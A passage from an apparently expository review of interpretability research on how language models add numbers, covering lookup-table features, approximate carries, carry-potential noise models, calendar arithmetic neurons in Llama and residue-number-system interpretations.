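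Lindsey and colleagues tested whether the model uses the feature here by replacing it with the one for "9 plus 9". The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the feature determines the last digit. This is good evidence that the model reuses part of its addition circuit outside explicit sums. Lindsey and colleagues leave open how the model recognises that a citation requires addition and how it finds the numbers to add.

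Claude can also use the result of a lookup in another calculation within the same forward pass, instead of giving it as the answer. For example, it completes the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. The features for 4+5 promote the answer 9, as they would in a plain sum. But other features indicate that the expression has a further step, and the two groups together activate later features that use 9 as an intermediate result.

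### How far the evidence reaches

Most of the detailed evidence on Claude comes from one sum, 36+59. The plots and an analysis of the connections between features cover all 10,000 sums, but the researchers tested the effect of suppressing features on very few prompts. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" changed the answer from 95 to 98, whose last digit could be read as the result of 9+9. But suppressing the features for "ends in 9" produced 91, although 6+6 would suggest 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

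Suppressing features for the operands' rough size weakened the rough path and left the last-digit path mostly intact, while suppressing last-digit features did the opposite. This supports the claim that the paths are separate. However, the intervention method nearly guarantees some of the direct effects of one feature on the next, so changes in the model's final answer are more informative.

The substitute model used to build the graph is also far from exact. The substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku reconstructed the MLP outputs with an error of 21.7%. For an 18-layer research model, the best substitute predicted the same next token as the original in only about half of a set of fairly difficult cases. Anthropic says that even on short, simple prompts, the method captures only a fraction of the total computation.

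*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) studies the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct directly, without the substitute. It covers the same 10,000 sums and scores each neuron by how well its contribution to the answer separates totals with a given last digit, such as 7, from all others. A score of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect separation. The best neuron for each last digit scored between 0.94 and 0.999. As a check, the study also scored neurons on remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9, which have no special role in decimal addition. Those scores stayed between 0.4 and 0.6.

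Neurons for the tens digit were less precise. One neuron in layer 20 scored about 0.93 both for totals with a 3 in the tens place and for totals with a 4, as expected if it responds to a range of sizes. The study suggests that such neurons may approximate the whole total instead of computing the tens digit. This result, from a different model and method, matches the division between an exact last digit and a rough size. But the study looked only for neurons that track properties of the total, so it provides no evidence about the lookup tables.

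How the two paths combine is less clear than what each contributes. A feature for totals ending in 95 could respond only when "near 92" and "ends in 5" are both active, because neither reaches its threshold alone. Ameisen and colleagues found that suppressing this feature spread the answers over a wider band than suppressing the lookup feature did, so the feature clearly affects the answer. Shifting the estimate from 92 to 89 and checking whether the answer becomes 85 would test the combination more directly. Claude got all 10,000 sums right, so there are no natural mistakes that could help settle the question.

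The method also becomes harder to use as numbers get longer. To add two six-digit numbers with an estimate and one exact digit, a model would need an estimate within 5 of a total that may exceed a million. Zhu and colleagues' probes recovered numbers from the size line far less precisely than that. If the model had the last two digits exactly, the estimate could be off by up to 49, and with the last three, by up to 499. But to get the last two digits exactly, the model has to work out whether the ones column carries into the tens column, so for long numbers it needs some way to handle carries.

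## The view that models work digit by digit with an approximate carry

The schoolbook algorithm for addition sums each column and carries from one column to the next. Several groups have found evidence that language models do a version of both. On this view, a model computes each digit of the answer largely independently of the others and estimates the carry from the digits to the right, rather than working through the columns from right to left. Most sums come out right, and most mistakes are digits that are off by one because the column to the right was close to the threshold for a carry.

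### Separate neurons for units, tens and hundreds

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues looked for separate processing of each digit column in models that read and write a three-digit number as a single token. Nothing in the input or output forces these models to separate the digits. The researchers gave Llama 3 8B 1,000 sums such as 347+231 and scored each MLP neuron by how well its activation distinguished the digit pairs in a given column. For example, a neuron that responds similarly to 157+431, 237+361 and 767+211 scores well for the units column, because all three sums have 7+1 there. The best-scoring neurons formed three largely separate sets, one for each column.

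They then swapped activations between sums. For example, they ran 261+512, which is 773, and copied the activations of the units neurons into the run on 347+231, which is 578. If these neurons control only the last digit, the answer should change to 573. The table shows how often these swaps produced exactly the intended answer in 200 pairs of sums.

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
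| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

The swaps show that Llama 3 8B processes the digit positions separately, but only in part. The hundreds swap was the cleanest. It raised the average probability of the intended answer from 0.23% to 45.79%, and no answer that also took another digit from the second sum gained much more than 5 points. The units swap was messier. The original answer lost 79 points, but the intended answer gained only 31 of them. Another 11 went to answers in which the tens digit had also changed, and about 30 went to numbers that don't combine the digits of the two results. The sets of neurons are also large, together containing about 60% of the neurons in each layer that Baeumel and colleagues searched.

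None of these sums involved a carry. In a further test, the second sum was 347+415, in which 7+5 carries a one into the tens column. Copying its units neurons into 347+231 should give 582 if those neurons also pass on the carry and 572 if they don't. Answers like 572 gained far more probability than answers like 582, so Baeumel and colleagues suggest that a separate mechanism handles carries. But their method was unlikely to find that mechanism, because they selected the neurons using only sums without carries. A neuron active only when a column carries would not have stood out.

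### Looking one column ahead

A model that writes the answer to 147+255 one digit at a time starts with the hundreds digit, which depends on whether the tens column carries. The tens digits add up to 9, so they carry only if the units do. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) propose that models predict the carry using only the next column to the right. If the two digits there add up to 8 or less, the model predicts no carry. If they add up to 10 or more, it predicts a carry, and if they add up to 9, the prediction is a guess.

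They tested this on Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, which both use one token per digit. They used 100 sums of each of five kinds, and the table shows how often the models got the hundreds digit right.

| Kind of sum | Example | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231+124=355 | 100% | 100% |
| Only the units carry | 236+125=361 | 100% | 99% |
| The tens digits carry by themselves | 252+163=415 | 100% | 99% |
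| Tens digits add up to 9, units don't carry | 256+142=398 | 71% | 86% |
| Tens digits add up to 9, units carry | 246+155=401 | 77% | 81% |

Linear probes gave a matching result. Just before the models wrote the hundreds digit, probes could read the answer's tens digit from the models' internal vectors much more accurately than its units digit, for which accuracy stayed below 24% at every layer. Baeumel and colleagues found a similar pattern in the neurons of Gemma 2 9B. When the model was about to write the hundreds digit, most neurons in the later layers were sensitive to the hundreds column. Only a few layers had a large set of neurons sensitive to the tens column, and none had a set for the units column.

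The models do better than the rule predicts. A tenth of all digit pairs add up to 9, so guessing whenever the next column adds up to 9 would give the right first digit about 95% of the time. With one solved example in the prompt, Mistral reached 97.5% and Gemma 98.0%. Baeumel and colleagues calculate a prediction of 97.4%, close to these results, but they treat all 19 possible totals of two digits, from 0 to 18, as equally likely. The table shows that the extra accuracy comes from the cases the rule can't decide, where the models were right 71% to 86% of the time instead of 50%. Some information about the units evidently reaches the hundreds digit, although it is unreliable.

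Adding more numbers makes carries harder to predict. With four numbers, the carry can be anything from 0 to 3, and looking ahead one column doesn't determine the carry when that column's total ends in 7, 8 or 9. Baeumel and colleagues predicted 87.8% accuracy on the first digit, though realistic digit frequencies would lower the prediction to 85%. Gemma got 90.7% of first digits right but only 55% of complete answers, while Mistral got 81.4% and 44%.

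Llama 3 8B produces all three digits of a three-digit answer at once, and it handled all five kinds of sum almost perfectly. It splits six-digit numbers into two tokens, and its accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply on sums like 111,382+111,634. There, a carry starts in the tens column and passes through the hundreds, where the digits add up to 9, into the thousands, which the model has to write as part of the first token. Baeumel and colleagues interpret this as the same one-digit lookahead. Since Llama resolves such chains within a token, the limit seems to apply to carries that cross from one token into the next.

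### Small transformers that learn to carry exactly

The transformer design does not rule out exact carrying. In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer transformer only on five-digit sums. To produce a digit in the middle of the answer, the model uses three adjacent columns, with one attention head for each. The first head supplies the last digit of the column's own sum. The second detects whether the next column to the right carries or adds up to 9, and the third detects whether the column beyond that carries. This is enough for 45+55=100 but not for 445+555=1000, where the carry has to pass through two columns that each add up to 9, and the model is unreliable on such sums.

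With two or three layers, small transformers can overcome this. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained 46 models on addition, subtraction or both. Of these, 29 made fewer than ten mistakes on a million test questions. From the models' internal values, Quirke and colleagues derived an exact method that works from left to right. It puts each column into one of three states:

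- 0 if the digits add up to 8 or less, so the column can't carry
- 1 if they add up to 10 or more, so it must carry
- U, for uncertain, if they add up to 9

In the last column, a total of 9 counts as 0 because nothing can carry into it. To find the carry into a digit, the method combines the states of the columns to its right, starting with the nearest:

combine(X, Y) = Y if X is U, and X otherwise.

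In 345+254, the tens column is U and the units column is 0, so no carry reaches the hundreds digit, which is 3+2, or 5, and the answer is 599. In 346+254, the units column is 1, so the U becomes a carry, the hundreds digit is 6 and the answer is 600. The method only has to distinguish three states, however long the numbers are.

There is good evidence that the models use this method. In a five-digit model, Quirke and colleagues kept only the 48 of 152 components that their map identified and replaced each of the others with its average. The model retained 94% of its accuracy, but retained none when they kept a random 48 instead. In four models they studied more closely, patching in a different value for just the deciding carry changed exactly the digit it should. They couldn't establish whether any single attention head selects the column that decides the carry. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based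 LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) also divides five-digit addition in a transformer into adding digit pairs, making carries and using them.

Quirke and colleagues altered 60% of these models' training examples to include more hard cases, such as long chains of 9s. In random ten-digit sums, the longest chains occur only about three times in 10,000. A language model learns from whatever sums people write, so it may benefit little from handling such chains exactly. Quirke and colleagues don't claim that large models use the method they describe, and they point to the circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku as evidence that large models add differently.

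### The carry as a noisy quantity

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose that a language model represents the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. They gave Qwen3-4B, which uses one token per digit, 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They recorded the final layer's vector before the model produced each digit of the answer and stopped at the first mistake, so the earlier digits were correct for every vector they analysed.

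They call the continuous quantity the carry potential. For the digit at position p, it is

Φₚ = Σⱼ rₚ₊ⱼ / 10ʲ,

where rₚ₊ⱼ is the sum of the digits in the column j places to the right. The whole-number part of Φ is the true carry. For the hundreds digit of 345+254, the tens column contributes 9/10 and the units column 9/100, so the potential is 0.99. The carry is 0 and the digit is 5. For 346+254, the potential is 0.9 + 0.10, or exactly 1, so the digit is 6. A model that relies on the potential has to tell 0.99 from 1.00, where the exact method only has to resolve one U.

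Wen and colleagues suppose that the model's estimate of Φ contains random noise ε, which follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The carry it uses is then the whole-number part of Φ + ε. If δ is the fractional part of Φ, the probability of an error is

P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ),

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The first term covers carries that are one too low and the second covers carries that are one too high. The best fit to Qwen3-4B's mistakes was σ ≈ 0.05, which gives these probabilities:

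| Carry potential | Probability of a wrong carry |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | practically 0% |
| 0.90 | 2% |
| 0.95 | 16% |
| 0.99 | 42% |

With this much noise, a model would turn the 5 in 599 into a 6 in 42% of attempts. The actual error rate for such a short sum is probably much lower, because the noise grows with the number of operands and their length. For sums of ten-digit numbers, σ rose from 0.05 with three operands to 0.12 with four and 0.25 with five.

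As predicted, the measured errors peak where the potential is close to a whole number and almost disappear halfway between whole numbers. The formula accounts for about 80% of the variation in the error rate. Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B show the same pattern, with σ of about 0.05 and 0.07 respectively. The pattern holds for digits in the middle of the answer but not for the first and last.

The vectors are also arranged as the account suggests. They form ten clusters, one for each digit the model is about to write, and each cluster is subdivided by the size of the carry. Vectors with the same column sum lie along a path through neighbouring clusters. For example, if the column's own digits add to 1, the path goes from the cluster for 1 to those for 2 and 3 as the carry rises from 0 to 2. The vectors for most wrong answers lie between clusters. Wen and colleagues drew these paths with UMAP, which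 flattens high-dimensional data into a plane and can distort distances, but distances in the original space showed the same order.

They also pushed individual vectors along a path and watched the answer change. Two correct answers far from a boundary changed only after a push of about 0.5, while two wrong answers near a boundary changed to the right digit after pushes of 0.1 and 0.3. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because moving a final-layer vector towards the cluster for 5 should raise the logit of 5 whatever the model did earlier. Any answer whose logit is only slightly above the next highest should also be easy to change.

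### Correcting the carry while the model writes

If the model computes the column sum correctly and misjudges the carry, some errors should be detectable as they happen. Wen and colleagues trained two probes on the final layer's vectors, one to read the last digit of the column sum and the other to estimate the carry potential. Before the model writes a digit, their method checks whether the digit fits the column sum plus a plausible carry, allowing the potential to be off by 0.1. If the digit doesn't fit, the method replaces it.

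Suppose the model is about to write 6 as the hundreds digit of 345+254 and the first probe correctly reads the column sum as 5. If the second probe estimates the potential at 0.8, the only plausible carry is 0, so the method changes the 6 to a 5. If the estimate is 0.95, a carry of 1 is also plausible and the 6 stays.

| Model and task | Correct digits | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, three 10-digit numbers | 86.3% → 89.6% | 28.1% → 32.4% |
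| Gemma 3 4B, three 10-digit numbers | 72.9% → 84.9% | 31.7% → 35.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, three 12-digit numbers | 93.3% → 94.6% | 56.3% → 57.1% |

In Qwen3-4B, the method fixed 30% of the wrong digits and left 98% of the right ones unchanged. Wen and colleagues conclude that the model often has the right information when it writes the wrong digit. That conclusion seems fair, but the gain doesn't depend on the carry potential. A simpler method, which trains one probe to predict the correct digit and always writes the probe's prediction, did slightly worse on Qwen3-4B but raised Qwen3-8B's share of correct answers to 64.4%.

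In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues removed the 0.1 tolerance and replaced one probe's reading at a time with the true value, which helps show where the errors arise. With both probes' readings, 86.7% of the digits were correct. Supplying the true column sum raised this to 90.5%, while supplying the true carry raised it to 96.0%. The final vector therefore contains a fairly reliable column sum and a less reliable carry, as expected if models work digit by digit with an approximate carry.

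This also limits how much of the correct carry the model can have kept. At the fifth digit of the answer, 657 of Qwen3-4B's 705 errors were off by one, and the method fixed only 96 of them. In most of the others, the potential the probe read was probably too close to a whole number or on the wrong side of it.

### Mistakes in sums of up to 100 digits

Evidence on the largest models comes mostly from their answers. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, asked six models to add two random numbers and write just the answer, with 100 sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most models already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code did much better, but it sometimes failed to use the tool or miscopied the result.

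Bie and colleagues define two kinds of error. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as though one of them had been shifted left or right. The sum of 555555 and 123456 is 679011, but an answer that begins with 567900 matches 5555550 + 123456. An answer counts as a misalignment error only if its first six digits match such a shifted sum, which a random answer would do only about 0.002% of the time.

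In a close-carry error, the first wrong digit is one too high when the column to its right, including any carry into it, adds up to 9, or one too low when that column adds up to 10. An example is writing 6 as the first digit of 345+254, where the tens column adds up to 9. If off-by-one errors were spread at random over the columns, only about a tenth would be close-carry errors. In the actual answers, these two combinations were much more common than any others.

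| Model | Mistakes that fit either kind |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were close-carry errors, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mainly misaligned the numbers. The percentages describe only the six models tested, all from 2024 or 2025. Newer models may make fewer or different mistakes.

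Tokenization seems to influence misalignment. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Like GPT-4, it splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so at other lengths the last token has only one or two digits. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which also appear to use three-digit tokens, most often shifted a number by three places. The Gemini and Gemma models, which use one token per digit, usually shifted it by one. These one-digit-token models tended to misalign numbers more often overall, so a shorter last token isn't the whole explanation.

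Errors on close carries were roughly independent of one another. If a model independently gets each close carry wrong with probability p, it should solve a sum with n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Bie and colleagues selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long, and counted how many close carries each model got right before its first error on one. The counts were close to this prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B, although several models did better than expected on the last close carry.

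### From the errors back to the mechanism

Misalignment errors are good evidence that a model works with columns. A rough estimate of the total could hardly reproduce six exact digits of a shifted sum, so the model must have paired individual digits, but paired the wrong ones. It may not have done this in a single forward pass, because some of the models that Bie and colleagues tested can write hidden intermediate steps before they answer, even when the prompt asks for only the answer.

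Close-carry errors are much less specific to this view. A model that has no columns or carries but estimates the total of 345+254 as 601 instead of 599 will also write 6 as the first digit. The two accounts are mathematically equivalent for this digit. The hundreds column adds up to 5 and the potential is 0.99, which together make 5.99, the total divided by 100. An error of 0.02 in the potential is therefore the same as an error of 2 in the estimate.

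Longer numbers distinguish the two accounts better. An error of 0.05 in the leading column of a ten-digit total is 50 million, which would make a single estimate of the total useless for digits further to the right. Yet Qwen3-4B's errors in the middle of its answers fit a noise level of about 0.05 relative to the digit it is writing. If it relies on estimates, it must make a new one for each digit, based mainly on the next few columns, which is very close to what the carry potential describes.

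An exact method that sometimes fails would also make close-carry errors. A model that uses the three states 0, 1 and U but occasionally resolves a U wrongly will make its mistakes where the next column adds up to 9, and the potential there is always close to a whole number. Wen and colleagues found the same pattern of errors in one of Quirke and colleagues' addition models before it was fully trained. At that stage its vectors also formed continuous paths between clusters, whereas the clusters were more isolated after training. Models may therefore learn a continuous carry before an exact one, but the error pattern isn't enough to tell which one a model is using.

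Comparing 340+250 with 345+254 would be a more direct test. The tens digits add up to 9 in both, so a model that looks only one column ahead should get the hundreds digit wrong equally often. The noise model with σ = 0.05 instead predicts an error rate of 2% for the first sum, which has a potential of 0.90, and 42% for the second, which has a potential of 0.99. Bie and colleagues put both cases in the same category, so their totals can't distinguish between these predictions.

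Researchers could also look for the components that compute the carry. Wen and colleagues found that, in Qwen3-4B, information about the carry increases in sharp steps in the outputs of attention layers, and that the MLP layers mostly follow. They haven't traced the full circuit. If attention supplies the carry in other models too, this could explain why Baeumel and colleagues, who searched only MLP neurons, found the columns but not the link between them.

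## Whether these are rival mechanisms or one

Suppose a neuron in Llama 3 8B fires when a sum ends in 4. Nikankin and colleagues would count it as one rule in a bag of heuristics. Kantamneni and Tegmark would expect to find the same neuron in a model that adds numbers by representing them on circles, because 4, 14 and 24 share a point on the circle of period 10. The two views conflict only if they lead to different predictions about something else, such as how the neuron responds to sums that end in 3 or which errors the model makes when a researcher removes the neuron.

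### One neuron, two descriptions

A neuron that reads only the circle of period 10 responds to a total s in proportion to cos(2π(s − 4)/10). The response is 1 for totals ending in 4, 0.81 for those ending in 3 or 5, and −1 for those ending in 9. A neuron that follows the rule "ends in 4" responds with 1 to totals ending in 4 and 0 to all others.

Nikankin and colleagues' labelling procedure can't distinguish these neurons, because for this rule it uses only the 10% of problems on which a neuron is most active. For the wave-shaped neuron, all of those problems have totals ending in 4, so it gets the label with a perfect score.

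The two kinds of response are also mathematically related. With θ = 2π(s − 4)/10, the strict rule is a sum of waves:

rule(s) = 1/10 + (1/5)(cos θ + cos 2θ + cos 3θ + cos 4θ) + (1/10) cos 5θ.

These waves have periods of 10, 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2. A set of ten strict detectors, one for each last digit, therefore carries the same information as circles with these five periods. Researchers have reported all of these periods except 3⅓ as strong in number embeddings.

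The other two accounts translate in the same way. For 36+59, the total of 95 lies 9.5 tenths of the way round the circle of period 100. In the digit-by-digit account, the tens digits add up to 8 and the carry potential is 1.5, which also makes 9.5. A slightly imprecise position on the same circle is a rough estimate of the total.

| Account | Source of the 5 in 95 | Source of the 9 in 95 |
|---|---|---|
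| Heuristics | Neurons for totals ending in 5 | Neurons for totals in the nineties |
| Circles | 180° on the circle of period 10 | 342° on the circle of period 100 |
| Estimate and last digit | Exact last digit | Estimate of about 92 |
| Digit by digit | Units column of 15 | Tens column of 8 plus a carry potential of 1.5 |

This equivalence applies to what a network encodes about the total. The accounts can still differ on how the network computes the total from the operands, and the best evidence on that comes from calendar questions.

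### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht et al.) shows that Llama 3.1 8B finds the month six months after August by adding 8 and 6 to get 14, then converting 14 into February. It does this even though language models arrange the months on a circle of twelve at the position where they read the month's name, and a model could find the answer by moving halfway round that circle.

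They asked the model about months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock. For steps of up to one full cycle, it was right 82% of the time on months, 92% on weekdays and 97% on hours. For steps between one and two cycles, accuracy fell to between 45% and 51%. Across all month questions, the model was always right when the answer fell in the same year and right 55% of the time when it fell in a later one. On a circle, the step from December to January is like any other, so the lower accuracy for later years is a first sign that the model isn't simply rotating.

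Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find where the model combines the month with the step. This method looks for a few directions in the residual stream, here at most 16 of 4,096 dimensions, where copying only those coordinates from another prompt changes the answer in a predicted way. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could replace the starting month, day or hour, or the size of the step, and get the predicted answer 93% to 99% of the time. Just after that MLP, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points and swapping the result began to work, so layer 18 evidently combines the starting point with the step. Yet probes detected no reliable circle of months, days or hours at the last position until layers 22 to 25.

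If the intermediate result is an ordinary number, it should transfer from a sum to a calendar question. Feucht and colleagues copied the result directions from "6+8=" into questions about months, expecting the answer February. Such patches produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, they worked about as often as the model normally answers correctly.

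The opposite patch is more revealing, where they copied the result of "six months after August" into an unrelated sum and predicted that the model would answer 14 (8 + 6). Patches from month questions gave the predicted total, or that total plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and never raised the probability of a month's name. Totals of 3 and 15 both mean March, but the patches produced different numbers for them, so the model had not yet reduced the total to a month. Even when the model had answered the original question wrongly, as with twenty months after October, the patch produced the correct total in 63% of cases.

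The extra 100 is also consistent with the circles. The periods that Feucht and colleagues found in layer 18 are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which all divide 100, so 14 and 114 occupy the same point on every circle. Calendar questions never involve totals of 100 or more, which may be why the patch doesn't supply a hundreds digit.

### The 28 neurons in layer 18

Feucht and colleagues then searched the layer's MLP for neurons whose output vectors lie largely within the result directions for plain sums. They found 28, about 0.2% of the layer. The same search found 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28.

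The table gives the model's accuracy with either the 28 neurons or all the layer's other neurons set to zero. The calendar questions use steps of up to one cycle.

| Task | Intact model | Without the 28 | With only the 28 in layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% |

The 28 neurons are nearly all that matters in the layer where the model forms the total. All other layers stayed intact, so these neurons aren't a complete mechanism for addition.

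The neurons fall into six groups, one for each period. A neuron whose activity repeats each time the total increases by 5 writes to the plane of the period-5 circle, and neurons from different groups write in perpendicular directions. Each neuron's output is like an arrow in its plane, with a length set by the neuron's activation. For "four hours after 18:00", the arrows in the period-5 group add up to one that points roughly at 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5. The other groups do the same for their own circles.

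This also helps explain how two positions on a circle become one, a step that Kantamneni and Tegmark left unexplained. Each of Llama's neurons multiplies two weighted sums. In the questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons have one sum that depends mostly on the starting hour and another that depends mostly on the step. In one of these neurons, the first sum responds to hours that are multiples of 5 and the second to steps that leave a remainder of 1 on division by 5. The neuron is therefore most active for one combination of remainders, like an entry in Claude's lookup table. It also multiplies a periodic function of one number by a periodic function of the other, as the trigonometric identities require, so in this case looking up a sum and rotating by an angle are the same operation described in two ways.

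The case is less clear-cut for plain sums, because both weighted sums in every neuron depend on both operands. Their product still includes terms that multiply one operand's coordinates by the other's, but also terms that the other neurons in the group would have to cancel.

Removing two of the 28 neurons would test the question about "ends in 4". One responds when the total is odd and the other when it is even, so both would count as heuristics in Nikankin and colleagues' scheme. Suppose the total is 14. If the remaining rules are strict, "leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5" still excludes 13 and 15 but allows 9 and 19, so the errors should be off by five. If the remaining neurons form smooth circles, 13 and 15 should be more likely errors than 9 and 19, because with equal weight on the five remaining circles they score 4.1 out of 5, compared with 1.8.

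When Feucht and colleagues removed the two neurons, probability moved to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. This favours smooth circular representations over strict rules, although a bag of rules with gradual boundaries would give the same result.

### Where this evidence is weak

Feucht and colleagues also tried to set the total directly. They trained probes on plain sums to find the circles, then moved the model's position on each circle to match a chosen total while it answered a calendar question. This worked well on average, but only after they made the circles ten times their normal size. Results varied between prompts, and steering mostly failed on "three months after January". Later layers must therefore use something besides these circles, and Goodfire calls the story "compelling, but incomplete". The patches between sums and months are better evidence because they use values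 that the model produced itself.

The weekdays don't match the expected numbers. When Feucht and colleagues moved results from weekday questions into sums, the answers were consistently four too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. For steering, the results were most consistent when they counted Saturday as 0. They chose both numberings after seeing what worked, and they say they don't understand how the model numbers the days.

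The conversion from 14 to February is also unexplained. Llama 3.1 8B does badly on direct questions such as "What is (6 + 8) mod 12?", even for totals in the same range as the calendar questions, so it doesn't seem to have a general remainder operation that it could apply to months. Its accuracy on month questions is 100% for totals up to 12, 68% for totals from 13 to 24 and 31% for totals from 25 to 36. The patches show that the total is often right when the final answer is wrong, so many of these errors must arise in the conversion.

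The search probably missed some neurons with long periods. When only the 28 neurons remained active in layer 18, most of the new addition errors were on sums of two large numbers. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and caution against assuming that other models work the same way.

### The same neurons for symbols, words and code

A bag of heuristics might contain different rules for different kinds of question. Naganna and colleagues tested this in July 2026 by comparing symbols, word problems and Python code. In each format, they ranked the neurons in the second half of Llama 3 8B by the effect of patching them, then kept those that ranked highly in all three. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer and decreased down the ranking. When the researchers replaced the activations of all but the shared neurons in those layers with their averages, the model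 kept nearly all of its performance on addition and subtraction.

They then looked at problems the model solved in one format but not another. For example, they copied the shared neurons' activations from a successful run in code into the failed run in symbols. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, while copying activations from the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

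Naganna and colleagues conclude that such failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from separate circuits. The experiment shows that the neurons have the same effect on the answer in every format. It is weaker evidence about the cause of the failures, because the activations copied from the successful run already contained the answer. The failed run may have gone wrong earlier, for instance when attention gathered the operands.

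The timing fits the calendar experiments, where layer 19 was the first layer in all three formats at which a linear probe could read more than half of the answers. That is one layer after the MLP that forms the total in Llama 3.1 8B. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude reuses its "6 plus 9" feature in tables and citations, which also suggests that models reuse the same machinery whenever a task requires addition.

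The rules that the labelling procedure assigns are less stable across formats than the set of neurons. Averaged over the four operations, only 30.6% of the shared neurons received exactly the same label types in all three formats. For addition written in symbols, 61% of all labels were for digits or remainders of the result. These repeat in regular cycles, so most of the heuristics could be circular representations seen one neuron at a time.

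### When parallel rules amount to an algorithm

The lack of a fixed order doesn't by itself separate a bag of heuristics from an algorithm, because some exact methods of addition have no fixed order either. A residue number system represents a number by its remainders on division by several numbers that share no common factor. With 7, 11 and 13, the remainders identify every number from 0 to 1,000, and 36+59 looks like this:

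| Divisor | Remainder of 36 | Remainder of 59 | Remainder of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 11 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 13 | 10 | 7 | 17 − 13 = 4 |

The only number up to 1,000 with remainders 4, 7 and 4 is 95. The three small additions can happen in any order or all at once. *Large Numbers, the Chinese Remainder Theorem, and the Circle of Fifths* explains that the remainders never affect one another, so there is nothing to carry. Turning the remainders back into an ordinary number is harder. A language model with one token per number can avoid that step because it scores every candidate answer, and each remainder can raise the logits of the candidates that fit it.

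Each row of the table alone is a heuristic in Nikankin and colleagues' sense. For example, "leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 7" fits 143 of the 1,001 possible answers. Together the rows are an algorithm, because a theorem guarantees that they identify the correct answer for every pair of numbers whose sum is in range. The method is still an algorithm despite its limited range, since the adding circuits in ordinary computers also work on numbers of a fixed size.

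McCracken and colleagues use the same theorem, the Chinese Remainder Theorem, to describe the Clock and the Pizza as one scheme. Suppose a small network adds modulo 66 and one of its neurons follows a wave that completes 11 cycles over the 66 numbers. The wave repeats every six numbers, so the neuron responds identically to numbers that have the same remainder when divided by 6. If the network adds modulo 67, the same wave repeats every 6.09 numbers and no two numbers match exactly. The neuron then responds to a group of numbers at nearly the same point in the cycle, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Neurons with other frequencies pick out other groups, and the correct answer is the number in all of these groups.

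They proved that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 59, their formula shows that ten random frequencies give at least an even chance that the correct answer scores higher than every other answer by half a point per frequency. For a modulus of 1,000, seventeen frequencies are enough. The number of frequencies they counted in trained networks also grew logarithmically with the modulus.

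McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out one abstract algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a disc in both kinds of network. Geometrically, it is a flattened version of the torus (the surface of a doughnut) that appears in networks that receive the two operands side by side. But this algorithm is broad enough to fit almost any network that combines several waves, so knowing that a network fits it reveals little about the steps inside. The evidence is also limited to small networks trained only on modular addition.

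Networks can also learn something closer to a real bag of rules. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on a task in which each symbol's meaning changed between sequences, so the network couldn't store a number's position on a circle in a symbol's embedding. Many of the problems were equivalent to modular addition. The networks learned to copy an answer that had already appeared, to recognise the symbol that acts like zero and to rule out answers by elimination. When copying was impossible, the zero rule could solve 28.7% of the problems and elimination another 39.1%. Each rule applies to only some problems, whereas a residue number system uses every remainder in every sum.

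Llama 3.1 8B's addition in layer 18 is closer to the residue number system, since every group of neurons contributes to every total. But unlike the moduli in that system, Llama's periods share common factors, and an exact remainder on division by 100 would determine all the others. The short circles therefore add precision rather than new information. No theorem guarantees the result, which depends on how noisy the long circles are.

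It seems fair to call this an algorithm of limited precision, carried out by neurons that each look like a heuristic. The conversion from totals to months is less clearly an algorithm, because it works only for familiar totals.

### Experiments that would separate the accounts

One test would be to gradually move the model's code for the last digit of the sum 36+59 from 5 to 7 while leaving the rest of the computation unchanged. The model's answer should pass through 96 on the way from 95 to 97 if the digits lie on a circle, but change directly from 95 to 97 if the model uses ten independent detectors.

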